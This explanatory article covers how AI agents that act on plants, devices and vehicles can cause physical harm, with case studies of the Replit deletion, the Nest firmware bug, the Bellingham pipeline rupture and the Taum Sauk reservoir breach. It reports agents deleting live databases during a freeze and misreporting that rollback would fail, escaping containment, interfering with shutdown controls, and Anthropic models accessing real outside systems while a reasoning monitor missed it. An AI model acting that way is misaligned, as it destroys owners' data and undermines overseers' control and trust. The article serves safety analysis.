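# AI agents that act on physical systems: how wrong commands and settings cause harm in plants, devices and vehicles

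## How a software command becomes a physical event

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, with or without a person approving each one. Most of the agents in the news work with code, databases, email and payment accounts. But software also runs pumps, furnaces, brakes and boilers, and an agent with the right tool can send commands to those too. Engineers use the term operational technology (OT) for the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes, to distinguish them from office information technology (IT). OT runs refineries, waterworks, power stations and factory lines. Cars and household devices contain smaller systems that work on the same principles.

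Software was causing physical accidents long before anyone connected a language model to a machine. Typically, someone changed a setting or sent out an update, and the equipment followed new instructions that did not fit the state it was in. AI agents can now change such settings and send such commands themselves. An agent works fast, and its only contact with the equipment is through the readings, documents and tools that people give it. Whether its mistake causes physical harm depends on the safeguards between the command and the equipment, and on how much time people have to step in.

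### The control loop

Nearly all automatic control runs in a loop with four parts. A sensor measures a quantity, such as the temperature of a room. A controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the value someone has set it to hold, and works out a command. An actuator (a valve, a pump, a heating element, a brake) turns the command into movement or heat. The process, here the air in the room, changes in response, and the sensor measures the change. Engineers call this a closed loop because the measured result of each action is used to determine the next.

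In an industrial plant, the controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeats a short cycle for as long as it has power. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a security study of language-model agents connected to real controllers, describes this cycle. The PLC reads its sensor values and stored data, evaluates its control logic using the operators' settings, and sends new commands to the actuators. Each pass is called a scan, and a PLC commonly completes many scans a second.

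A new setpoint acts through the controller, changing what it does on every scan from then on, so a wrong setpoint keeps producing wrong commands until somebody corrects it. But a valid write to a controller may well have no lasting effect because, as Zhou and colleagues note, the control logic can overwrite the value.

Most equipment also has interlocks, logic that blocks an action unless specified physical conditions are met. For example, a pump will not start while its outlet valve is shut. Plants that contain dangerous materials add independent protection layers, and the process industry has a standard for how much protection those layers must provide.

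### The layers of a plant, and where an agent can sit

A large plant has hundreds or thousands of such loops, and people need to watch them, coordinate them and eventually bill someone for the product. The usual map of all this is the Purdue model, which sorts the computers of a plant into levels by their distance from the physical process. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, use the model in guidance on AI in OT that they wrote with seven partner agencies. Their list of established and potential AI uses runs like this:

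| Level | What is there | AI uses on the agencies' list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | None directly; the devices supply data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or help keep a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control systems (SCADA), through which operators watch and command equipment | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
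| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and historians, which store past readings | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | Language models and agents for business workflows; analysis of OT data alongside IT data |

According to the agencies, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5 and may use data exported from the lower levels. An agent at level 4 or 5 that can only read exported data cannot open a valve, though it may mislead a manager.

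An agent's commands pass through fewer checks at each lower level of the control system. At level 3, an agent might recommend a setpoint that an operator checks and types in. An agent with write access to the SCADA system at level 2 changes the setpoint itself, and the controller carries out the change within a scan or two. Only the interlocks and protection layers can then stop a harmful change. In many machines, an agent that writes or edits the PLC's program can also change the interlocks, because they are part of that program.

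For safety purposes, an agent belongs to the level it can write to, and the location of its computer hardly matters. An agent that runs in a distant data center but has a tool that writes SCADA setpoints is a level 2 device.

Cars and household products mostly lack this stack of levels. The manufacturer sends an over-the-air update (new software delivered by radio, without a workshop visit) straight to the device, and one release can reach every customer's home. The device may hold the sensor, the controller and the switch for the actuator in a single housing.

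### A deleted database and a cold house

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that rolling back to an earlier saved state would not work.

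The data was recovered, but accounts differ on how. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, LatestLY reproduces his post saying "the rollback did work", and SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup.

A routine test run could have caused the deletion. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the incident offline to test the reported cause, a database shared between development work and the live site. In the reconstruction, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search function, and a sensible agent runs the project's tests to check its fix. The tests begin by recreating the table of executives, which deletes 1,206 real records because the tests are connected to the live database. Current models deleted the records in about half of the sessions. When the same tests used a temporary database, the records remained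 intact in all 15 sessions.

The other error happened a decade earlier and involved no AI agent. In December 2015 Nest, a maker of internet-connected thermostats, sent out firmware version 5.1.3. The Register's *Nest thermostat owners out in the cold after software update cockup* (2016) quotes Nest's vice president for engineering, Matt Rogers, saying that the update contained a bug "that didn't show up for about two weeks". In January thermostats stopped responding, many drained their batteries, and heating systems received no commands.

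NDTV's *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, a column first published by The New York Times, describes one such night. The author had set the thermostat to 70 degrees Fahrenheit (21°C). A crying baby woke the household at four in the morning. The thermometer in the baby's room read 64 degrees (18°C), and the Nest was off.

eWeek's *Nest Issues Update to Fix Thermostat Glitches* (2016) reported on January 18 that Nest had sent out a corrective update over the air. Nest said it had fixed the problem for 99.5 percent of its customers. An update cannot reach a device with an empty battery, so some owners had to follow a nine-step procedure, which they could not do while travelling. It began with taking the thermostat off the wall and charging it from a USB cable for 15 minutes, and later required at least another hour of charging.

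Neither The Register nor NDTV reports an injury. Owners worried about frozen pipes, and according to the column, a freezing house can also harm people who are old or ill. In safety engineering terms, the update created a hazard, a system state that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions. The same bug might have killed someone if the week had been colder or a frailer person had been asleep in the house.

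### Where physical errors differ from digital ones

Reversing a command does not undo the physical changes it has already caused. A database can be restored from an identical copy because it is nothing more than its contents, but closing a valve does not remove acid that has already spilled. Similarly, Nest's software repair got owners' thermostats working again, but their homes had already been cold for a night in early January.

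Digital errors are not always reversible. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with a machine-written summary in that organization's incident monitor, describes a coding agent that deleted a rental platform's production database and all its backups. The company had a 30-hour outage and lost a significant amount of data. A database owner can prepare to reverse such an error by keeping one copy where the agent cannot touch it, an option that the owner of a boiler does not have.

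Physical failures also limit the time available to prevent damage. A software outage gets more expensive by the hour, but a good backup doesn't degrade while engineers take the time they need to restore it properly. A house without heat cools at a rate that depends on its walls and the weather, and its pipes can freeze while the owner is still waiting for support. The Nest bug made this worse because it stayed hidden for two weeks, so owners had no reason to connect the failure with an update they might not have noticed.

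A physical action may finish well after the command is sent, or not at all. When a database reports a successful deletion, the rows are gone, but a controller that sends "close" to a valve has only put a signal on a wire. The valve may take half a minute to close, stick halfway, or have no power. A program can tell a gripper to release a part, then move the arm away while the fingers are still closing or only half open. Zhou and colleagues rightly tell agents that reading a value back from the controller confirms the write, but only feedback from the process can show a physical effect. During the columnist's night with the Nest, for example, the thermostat was set to 70 degrees but the room was at 64.

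That feedback comes from sensors, which can be wrong. A database query reads a stored value directly, but a level sensor often measures something else, such as the pressure at the bottom of a tank, which software converts into a level by assuming the liquid has a certain density. If the tank holds a liquid with a different density, the calculated level will be wrong. Sensors also drift, clog, freeze and come loose. The controller has no other information about the process, so it acts on a wrong reading as if it were correct. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to train staff to check AI outputs against alternative evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings and human senses.

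Finally, some actions that are harmless in an office, such as rebooting a computer, are serious interventions in a plant. At worst, a needless restart in an office usually means losing an unsaved document. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, describes an agent that researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology trained to defend a replica of an industrial network with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. The agent sees six counts of network traffic per interval and uses them to decide whether to do nothing, reset one of the supervisory computers, reset one of the tank processes, or reset every host in the supervisory and control sections at once. Each reset can briefly interrupt operations. The agent cannot tell from the traffic counts whether a tank is half empty or about to overflow, and the researchers have left operational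 safety for future work.

### Illustrative example: three minutes at a tank

The following numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the kind that plant engineers do. A tank has 6 cubic meters of free space. Someone, or some agent, wrongly opens the inlet valve, and liquid flows in at 2 cubic meters a minute with nothing flowing out. The time until the tank overflows is the free volume divided by the net inflow:

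6 m³ ÷ 2 m³ per minute = 3 minutes

Within those three minutes, somebody has to notice the mistake, decide what to do and act, and the action has to take effect. Suppose the valve takes 30 seconds to close and the flow falls steadily to zero as it does. Another half a cubic meter flows in while the valve closes, so the close command has to arrive while there is still room for that much. That is when 5.5 cubic meters have flowed in, or 2 minutes and 45 seconds after the mistake, at the latest.

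If the high-level alarm sounds when 4 cubic meters are left, one minute has already passed, and the operator has 1 minute and 45 seconds to read the alarm, work out which valve is responsible and send the command. That is plenty of time for an operator who is at the screen with only one alarm showing. It is much less comfortable for someone who is on the telephone, faces thirty alarms, or assumes that the agent had a good reason to open the valve and tries to find it.

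An agent that checks the level every five minutes gives no protection here. One reading could show 6 cubic meters free, and by the next, 4 cubic meters would have spilled onto the ground. If the level sensor is stuck, there is no limit to how long the agent could take to notice.

Designers can extend the three minutes with a larger tank or a narrower inlet pipe, and an outlet that drains half a cubic meter a minute extends them to four. They can also add protection that doesn't depend on people, such as a separate level switch that closes a separate valve regardless of what the controller or the agent does. A closed valve is a safe state for this tank, a condition in which it poses no unacceptable risk. Not every process has such a simple safe state. Shutting off cooling water, for instance, can be the most dangerous thing to do in a plant.

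### Four ways for a control action to be unsafe

Wrongly opening the valve is only one way to flood the yard. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has studied accidents in software-controlled systems for decades, sorts unsafe control actions into four kinds. She counts a control action as unsafe if taking it, or not taking it, would lead to a hazard in a particular context. The examples in the table are illustrations.

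| Unsafe control action | At the tank | In a heated building |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Nobody and nothing sends the close command | The thermostat has no power and never calls for heat |
| Given when unsafe | The inlet opens while the tank is almost full | The boiler fires while something blocks its flue |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The close command arrives after 2 minutes and 55 seconds | Gas flows before the fan has cleared the burner chamber |
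| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The drain pump runs on after the tank is empty and overheats | The heating cuts out before the outer pipes have thawed |

The last row applies only to actions that have a duration. A single "open" command has no length, while pumping and heating do.

In this scheme, the same command can be safe or unsafe depending on context. Whether it is safe to open an inlet valve, for example, depends on the state of the tank, so a list of forbidden commands can never be complete. The top row, which covers needed commands that are not given, deserves more attention than it gets. The Nest failure belongs there because the thermostats stopped issuing commands rather than issuing a dangerous one. Many safeguards for AI agents require a person to approve each proposed action. That person can stop the agent from opening a valve that should stay shut, but if the agent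 never proposes closing a valve that should be closed, the person has nothing to approve or refuse.

### Correct software, unsafe system

Software can make any of the four errors while fully meeting its specification. Suppose the tank's specification requires the controller to open the inlet when the level falls below 40 percent and close it at 90 percent. A programmer implements this correctly, and the tests confirm it. If the level sensor then sticks at 35 percent, the controller opens the inlet and holds it open, flooding the yard. The program is correct, but it was specified for a working sensor. Even with a working sensor, the tank can overflow if a maintenance crew has fitted a stronger inlet pump that fills the last tenth of the tank before the valve finishes closing.

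Testing a program against its specification finds only the places where the two disagree, so it misses any false assumption they share. Leveson has long argued that accidents involving software come far more from flawed requirements than from coding mistakes. A program alone is just information and cannot hurt anyone, but once it controls a valve, its safety depends on the valve, the liquid and who is standing nearby. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on automatic protection working correctly, and "correctly" has to mean that the program is safe in its physical setting as well as that it matches its specification.

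The Replit deletion has the same structure. In the reconstruction by Wang and colleagues, the tests work as written and recreate a table, but they cause damage because a configuration points them at live data.

To find out what would reduce the harm, the same researchers added a warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would drop the production database. Harm fell for all five models, to 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of equal length that left out the hazard barely helped, and harm stayed between 83 and 98 percent. Most of the harm also remained when the note stated the fact without the consequence, or repeated the rule. The models apparently had trouble inferring from "this is the production database" that running the tests would destroy it. An agent in a plant could similarly have the level reading on its screen and still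 open the valve. The experiment covered only digital tasks, however, so the same warnings may not work for physical systems.

### What the agent incident records of 2026 contain

Wang and colleagues collected 253 reports of agent incidents first published between January 2025 and October 2026, of which 199 met their criteria. The count rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026, mostly because incidents without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. The researchers sort the 199 incidents into ten settings, none of which is a plant, a building or a vehicle. Coding is the largest setting, followed by AI developers' test environments. Others include browsers, personal assistants, payments and cloud operations.

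Of the 199 incidents, 72 caused real-world harm, and 62 of those 72 involved no attacker. In 32 cases the harm was lost data, in 10 it was disclosed data, and in 10 an agent got out of the environment meant to contain it. The most common cause, with 23 cases, was a wrong target, meaning that the agent took the right kind of action but on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount. An agent could make the same mistake in a plant, for example by confusing two pumps with nearly identical names.

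A second, broader collection, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), contains 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 onward. In 336 of them, a generative AI system, such as a language model, took the action itself, and 81 of those caused real harm. The rest are mostly weaknesses that researchers found or demonstrated before anyone was harmed. The registry also has 44 records of physical machines that run on other kinds of AI, and 43 of these involve real harm.

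The contrast between 81 of 336 and 43 of 44 probably means little, because security researchers publish many demonstrations against chatbots and coding agents, whereas physical machines tend to enter the public record only after something has gone wrong. Kumar and colleagues warn against inferring a failure rate from their counts, since nobody knows how many agents ran without incident.

There is little evidence either way on whether agents built on language models have physically injured anyone. Machines with other kinds of autonomy have caused injuries, as when a Cruise robotaxi hurt a pedestrian in a collision in October 2023. Wang and colleagues list no injuries among the main harms they identify, but those harms cover only 52 of their 72 cases, and the other 20 could include one. Kumar and colleagues give no count of injuries. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had 30 incidents in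 October 2026, and the types that *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) lists are file and database deletions, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls.

These published summaries document no case of a language-model agent injuring someone through equipment, but that does not show it has never happened. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that there may be much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. The simplest explanation for the lack of documented cases is that few such agents have controlled physical equipment.

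Four incidents from 2026 are relevant to physical systems, although none involved one. In an assessment published that September, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described how its models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during security tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the systems they reached were real.

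Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that the system was real. When Anthropic showed individual outputs from the incident to other instances of the model, without the earlier history, those instances were much more likely to see them as signs of a real system. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the system was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

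A second model spent a long time testing whether its internet was real and concluded that it was working on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped once it recognized the mistake, but in most re-runs from points in the same episode it continued. Anthropic calls the pattern "biased reasoning" and pairs it with recklessness in pursuit of a task. The company considers this behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything.

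That reassurance may hold for the attacks, but the confusion about what is real is harder to dismiss, because engineers routinely rehearse control software on simulators, sometimes with the same screens and commands as the plant. An agent could open a simulated valve many times and then receive a live connection that looks the same. In the cybersecurity cases, Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too concluded from the reasoning that nothing was real. Anyone who supervises an agent in a plant would do better to watch a level gauge that the agent cannot write to.

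## The Bellingham pipeline rupture of 1999: a database change on a live control system

On June 10, 1999, a gasoline pipeline burst in Bellingham, Washington, less than half an hour after an employee added records to a database on the computers that ran it. The employee had sent no command to any pump or valve. About 237,000 gallons (900 cubic meters) of gasoline escaped into a creek that flows through a city park, and the fuel caught fire an hour and a half later. Two ten-year-old boys died of burns the next day. An 18-year-old man, probably overcome by the fumes, drowned in the creek. Eight other people had minor inhalation injuries.

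The line belonged to Olympic Pipe Line Company, whose 400-mile network carried fuel from refineries in northwest Washington as far south as Portland, Oregon. Two operators ran the network through a SCADA system from a control center in Renton, near Seattle. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington, June 10, 1999* (2002). Its investigators relied on computer logs and what other employees told them, because the operator running the burst line and his supervisor declined to talk during a criminal investigation.

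### The afternoon of June 10

Shortly before 3 p.m. the system administrator, a pipeline operator temporarily assigned to computer work, began creating two records to hold pump vibration data. He had no formal training in the SCADA software. When database errors began to appear in the logs, he repeatedly checked the format of his records, found nothing wrong, concluded that something else was causing the errors and left the control center.

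Meanwhile, one of the operators was switching the gasoline from one customer's storage site to another's. A switch normally raises the pressure in the line, and operators relieve it by starting a second pump at Woodinville, a station farther downstream, but this time the command to start it failed.

| Time (p.m.) | Minutes from rupture | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 3:10 | −18 | The error logs begin to show database errors |
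| 3:18 | −10 | The operator ends delivery to the first customer |
| 3:19 | −9 | The Woodinville pump fails to start; the interval between sensor readings grows from about 3 seconds to about 30 |
| 3:21 | −7 | The interval grows to more than 400 seconds |
| 3:24 | −4 | An electrician at Allen station shuts down a pump there after a call from the operator |
| 3:25 | −3 | Bayview terminal, just upstream of Allen, shuts down without a command |
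| 3:27 to 3:28 | −1 to 0 | Bayview's inlet valve closes; pressure just upstream rises from 215 to 1,494 pounds per square inch (psi), or from 15 to 103 bar |
| 3:28 | 0 | The pipe ruptures about 23 miles upstream of Bayview |
| 3:48 | +20 | Sensor readings return to their normal rate |
| 4:11 to 4:18 | +43 to +50 | The operator reopens the valve and restarts pumping |
| 4:29 | +61 | Leak detection software issues an alert |
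| 4:34 | +66 | Valves on either side of the rupture finish closing |
| 5:02 | +94 | The gasoline ignites |

Nobody in the control center appears to have known at 4:11 that the pipe had burst. The Bayview valve had closed many times before, and the line had always restarted without trouble. The only data that showed a rupture were the pressures upstream of the valve, which had dropped back to 230 psi by 3:29. Those readings were on the backup computer and probably did not become available until 4:04 or later. Even then, the operator would have had to build his own display to see them, because Olympic still had not finished its Bayview screens six months after the terminal opened.

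The leak detection software ran on a separate computer but needed at least 15 minutes of data from the SCADA system. A minute and a half after the software's alert, the operator started another pump. At about the same time, an Olympic employee on his way home smelled gasoline at a bridge and called the control center. The operator then began closing valves. Olympic estimated that the restart released 1,890 of the 5,638 barrels lost, about a third.

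### How a database edit took away control

The same SCADA computer collected readings from the field, drew the operators' screens, passed on their commands and kept the historical database that the administrator was extending. Everyone at Olympic shared one login with administrator rights. According to the NTSB, a task run under that login could take all of the computer's resources, ahead of pipeline control.

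The Research and Special Programs Administration (RSPA), then the federal pipeline regulator, gave a preliminary explanation five weeks after the accident in an advisory bulletin, *Potential Service Interruptions in Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition Systems* (1999). The control system's processor was already 65 to 70 percent busy in normal operation. After the database error, attempts to repair the problem took processing capacity away from the system's other work just as the disturbance in the pipeline was giving it more readings to process, and the operators' commands did not get through.

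The readings also became too infrequent to be useful. They were more than 400 seconds apart, so a value on the screen could be nearly seven minutes old, while the surge at Bayview took about one minute.

Olympic had a backup computer for such failures, but the system automatically copied database changes to it, including the new records. The administrator tried to delete them from the backup before switching over, but by his account it never came up fully "healthy and alive". The only remaining option was to telephone the stations. This worked for Allen, where an electrician was on duty, but Woodinville had no staff.

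The automatic protection at Bayview kept working and closed the inlet valve whenever pressure inside the terminal reached 700 psi. Equipment there could take 740 psi, while the pipeline could run at nearly twice that. Closing the valve protected the terminal but endangered the damaged pipe upstream, because gasoline still coming from the north pressed against the closed valve.

Leveson sorts unsafe control actions into four kinds. The failed pump start is the first kind, in which a needed command never arrives. The operator did issue the command, but the effect on the pump was the same as if no one had. The restart is the second kind, in which a command is given when it is unsafe.

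### The five causes

The Seattle Times' *NTSB faults pipeline firm in deadly 1999 explosion* (2002) quotes the NTSB's acting chairwoman, Carol Carmody, as describing a "litany of failures all around". The NTSB named five probable causes. The oldest dated to 1994, when a contractor, IMCO General Construction, damaged the pipe while digging at a water treatment plant, and Olympic inspected the work inadequately. The fracture began at a gouge that had removed about a fifth of the pipe wall.

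Second, Olympic misjudged its inspection data. An instrument sent through the pipe in 1991 found nothing at that spot. A second run in 1996 reported three anomalies nearby, and a different instrument found a dent there in 1997. An engineering assistant assessed one of the anomalies with formulas meant for corrosion and did not check when other pipes had been laid across the line. A crew found the ground too wet to dig, and Olympic later decided digging was unnecessary.

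The third cause was Olympic's failure to test Bayview's safety devices under realistic conditions. A relief valve should have diverted gasoline to a tank before the inlet valve had to close. The manufacturer had misread the specification and delivered the relief valve set to open at 100 psi. When it opened too early during the first filling, mechanics replaced its spring with one that turned out to be identical and raised the setting to 700 psi. The higher setting compressed the spring so far that the valve became unreliable, and in tests after the accident it stayed shut at almost 800 psi. A mechanic had tested the new setting several times, but only on the small pilot mechanism that triggers the valve.

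Fourth, Olympic did not find out why the inlet valve kept closing. It had closed 41 times in less than six months, and the upstream pressure exceeded 1,000 psi in 13 of those cases. The company treated the closures as normal because the valve was working as designed.

The fifth cause was the practice of doing database development on the SCADA system while it was running the pipeline.

### How much the software change explains

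The accident required both a damaged pipe and a pressure surge. The NTSB concluded that an undamaged pipe would probably have survived the surge. Modeling put the pressure at the rupture at 1,433 psi, slightly below the permitted maximum of 1,440 psi, and the pipe had passed a test at 1,820 psi in 1966. The Board also concluded that with a responsive SCADA system, the operator could probably have prevented the pressure increase that burst the pipe. The 41 earlier valve closures support this conclusion, because each time operators kept the pressure upstream of the valve at or below 1,339 psi and the pipe held.

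The link between the new records and the slowdown is less certain. The errors began minutes after the administrator entered the records, and the trouble ended after a supervisor deleted them. The administrator also noticed a typing error in the records that he said had not been there earlier. The NTSB judged from this that the database work was the likely cause. But the software's vendor and Equilon, the company that supplied most of Olympic's senior managers, could not reproduce the slowdown, even after checking the program line by line and repeatedly adding faulty records. The NTSB could not determine whether a shortage of processing capacity contributed.

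The software change was therefore probably the trigger. It explains why the pipe burst that afternoon, but not why the pipe was so weak or why a routine switch of customers could slam a valve shut. With a sound pipe or a working relief valve, the same database error would probably have briefly disrupted the control center without bursting the pipe.

### Testing changes away from the live system

In its letter *Safety Recommendation*, the NTSB asked the regulator, RSPA, to advise every pipeline company with a SCADA system to set up a separate off-line workstation. Companies would develop and test changes there, and install them on the live system only once the changes were free of errors and caused no side effects for operators. The NTSB also recommended better guidance on testing relief valves. By then, Olympic had installed a separate test computer and more powerful SCADA machines.

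RSPA responded with a milder bulletin, *Pipeline Safety* (2003), telling companies that they "should consider" off-line testing and warning that a test machine may not reproduce the timing and load of the live system. That limitation is serious in this case, because specialists had deliberately tried to cause the slowdown and failed. The two records might well have passed an off-line test, and the NTSB wrote only that such testing "may" have caught the errors.

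RSPA also advised companies to schedule significant changes for times when they expect no major change in pipeline operations. This precaution can help even if no one finds the fault beforehand. If the administrator had waited for steady flow, the computer could still have frozen, but the operator would have been much less likely to need it urgently.

The NTSB later studied pipeline control systems more broadly in *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines*, after several accidents in which operators had responded late to signs of a leak on their screens. In 2006 Congress told the regulator to act on three of the study's recommendations, covering screen design, alarm reviews and operator training. RSPA's successor, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), did so in a binding rule on control rooms, *Pipeline Safety* (2009). PHMSA had first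 proposed that companies check every data point in their existing systems against the equipment in the field. It dropped the idea after companies objected to the cost, reasoning that normal operation would already have exposed old errors and that new ones are most likely to enter when someone makes a change.

The version in force in August 2026, eCFR's *Control room management*, requires companies to check screens against field equipment after changes that affect safety. At least once a year, they must test any backup SCADA system and their communication plan for running the line manually. They must also coordinate changes that could affect the control room with its staff. But the rule does not explicitly require off-line tests of software changes, and comparing screens with equipment would probably not reveal a database record that only slows the computer down. The rule may also have kept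 some old systems in service. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Control Room Management Best Practices* (2015) reported that some companies had put off SCADA upgrades because changes trigger many of the rule's heavier duties.

After the accident, regulators also required companies to schedule any dent on the top of a pipeline for evaluation and repair within 60 days. According to the NTSB, this rule would have covered the damage at Bellingham.

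### An agent with administrator rights

An AI agent with the administrator's access could cause the same failure without a tool to open valves or start pumps. Historical records are normally kept a level above operator control, but at Olympic both depended on the same processor, so write access to the records was probably enough to stall the operators' commands. Human approval might not help much, because a request to add two records for pump vibration data looks harmless.

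The administrator checked his work by looking at the records and error logs, but the clearest sign of danger was the growing interval between sensor readings. An agent that only checks its own entry would miss that too. Whoever sets up an agent could have it monitor the interval, stop work when readings slow down and alert the operators at once. They could also give it a separate login with a limit on computing resources, which Olympic's operating system already supported. That login would also provide a record of the agent's actions, whereas Olympic's shared login left no record of who had done what.

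Deleting the records seems to have restored the computer, but the pipe had ruptured more than 15 minutes earlier. The time to warn the operator was 3:10, when the first errors appeared and he had not yet ended the first delivery. The NTSB thought a prompt warning might have changed what he did next.

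## The Taum Sauk reservoir failure of 2005: protective settings that no longer protected

On the night of December 13, 2005, a pump overfilled the mountaintop reservoir at Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric plant in southeastern Missouri. The plant's controllers ran all night and followed their settings, unlike Olympic's control computers, which stalled when the operators most needed them. At about 5:15 the next morning, the reservoir's wall gave way, and some 4,300 acre-feet of water (1.4 billion gallons, or 5.3 million cubic meters) drained out in about 25 minutes.

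The flood destroyed the house of the superintendent of Johnson's Shut-Ins State Park and swept away the family of five inside. Rescuers soon found the superintendent clinging to a tree, but took another hour and a half to find his wife and three children, the youngest seven months old. The children reached the hospital in critical condition, with hypothermia and breathing problems, but all recovered. Drivers on a nearby highway climbed onto the roofs of their vehicles. Nobody died, largely because few people visit the park before dawn in December.

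The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses the plant, sent its staff to investigate. FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) contains their evidence on the instruments and software. FERC also appointed three outside engineers, who judged the technical causes in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006).

### How the pumps were supposed to stop

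Taum Sauk stores energy by using two pumps to lift water to its upper reservoir at night, when power is cheap. By day, the water runs back down through the same machines and generates electricity. Operators at another plant controlled Taum Sauk remotely for its owner, AmerenUE.

The upper reservoir had no spillway, the overflow channel that most dams have. No river fed it, so the designers relied on automatic controls to stop the pumps before it overflowed. A ring of piled rock topped by a 10-foot concrete wall held the water. Over four decades the rock had settled unevenly by one to two feet, and by 2005 the lowest panel of the wall stood about a foot lower than the wall beside the water-level instruments.

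AmerenUE replaced those instruments in the fall of 2004, while it was lining the reservoir with a plastic membrane to stop leaks. In the new system, three pressure sensors near the bottom measured the weight of the water above them. A PLC averaged their readings, converted the result into a water level, and stopped first one pump and then the other at preset levels. As a backup, two probes hung near the top of the wall, one slightly higher than the other. Water touching either probe completed an electrical circuit that could stop the pumps. Each probe was wired to a different PLC, so the failure of one PLC could not disable both.

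The important heights are easiest to follow when measured from the lowest point of the wall.

| Level | Height relative to the lowest point of the wall |
|---|---|
| Full reservoir before the 2004 work | 2 feet below |
| Full reservoir after it | 1 foot below |
| Backup probes as installed, November 2004 | 12 and 9 inches below |
| Backup probes as staff found them, September 2005 | 5 and 8 inches above |
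| Highest water on December 14, 2005 (FERC staff estimate) | About 8 inches above |

The reservoir lost its first foot of margin because the operators kept filling it to the same reading after more accurate instruments replaced the old gauge. The old gauge was fixed to the wall and had sunk about a foot with it, so AmerenUE believes the water had been a foot lower than the operators thought. The company also stopped lowering the reservoir by seven feet every winter, a precaution against leaks that froze on the crest, because the liner had mostly fixed the leaks.

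### Sensors that read low

To avoid piercing the new liner, the designers did not bolt the pipes that held the instruments to the concrete. The pipes hung from two steel cables anchored only at the top and bottom of the slope. The installation contractor had warned in October 2004 that an earlier design did not anchor the pipes well enough, and the replacement was also too weak. Hendron and colleagues concluded that water rushing in from the pumps had pushed the pipes sideways.

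Each pressure sensor hung inside its pipe on a cable of fixed length. When the pipe bowed, the path along it became longer, so the end of the cable sat higher up the slope. With less water above it, the sensor measured a lower pressure, and the PLC, still set for the sensor's original position, calculated a level that was too low. According to FERC's geometry, a bow of about 17 feet in a 119-foot stretch of pipe would lift the sensors by 4 feet. An error in this direction is dangerous because a low reading keeps the pumps running.

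### Corrections in software

On September 25, 2005, winds from the remnants of Hurricane Rita drove waves over the reservoir wall. The water cut gullies up to a foot deep at the base of the wall, and repairs took 79 tons of gravel. Two days later, in calm weather, the plant superintendent climbed onto a vehicle to look over the wall and found the water within four inches of the top, although the instruments indicated a foot of margin.

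Staff then removed one of the three sensors from the average because it disagreed with the others, and added 0.4 feet to the average of the remaining two. The superintendent wrote in an email that the discarded sensor had been reading a foot too high and that removing it raised the average, but removing the highest of three readings should lower the average.

In early October staff saw that the pipes had bent and knew this would make the readings too low. On October 7 they lowered the automatic stop for the last pump by two feet, "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls". This cautious change gave up some storage, but it allowed only for a fixed error, and the pipes were still moving. Staff checked the level by eye only once a week.

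By mid-December the readings were about four feet too low. The last pump was set to stop at an indicated level three feet below the lowest point of the wall, so it would now stop only when the real level was about a foot above that point.

A pressure gauge in the power plant at the foot of the mountain could have revealed the error. It showed the reservoir's level whenever the water in the tunnel was still, as it was for hours on most days. On the morning of December 13 it read 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir sensors. That night, shortly after the second pump started, the sensors' reading stayed flat for 12 minutes, although two pumps should have raised it by two feet. Hendron and colleagues think that the sensors were sliding upward as fast as the water rose, and that this slip was the main reason the last pump did not stop automatically. The system recorded how fast the level changed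 but, according to FERC, had no alarm for an implausible rate.

### Backup probes above the wall

The backup probes existed for exactly this situation. Both worked when the investigators tested them afterward, but they hung too high.

On November 30, 2004, two weeks after the reservoir reopened, a probe stopped a pump while the indicated level was a foot below the normal full mark. The next day a consulting engineer raised the probes by several inches and added a 60-second delay so that a brief splash would not stop the pumps. On September 30, 2005, staff measured the probes at 7 and 4 inches below the top of the wall. Those measurements were correct for the wall beside the probes, but the tops of 33 wall panels elsewhere were lower than the upper probe.

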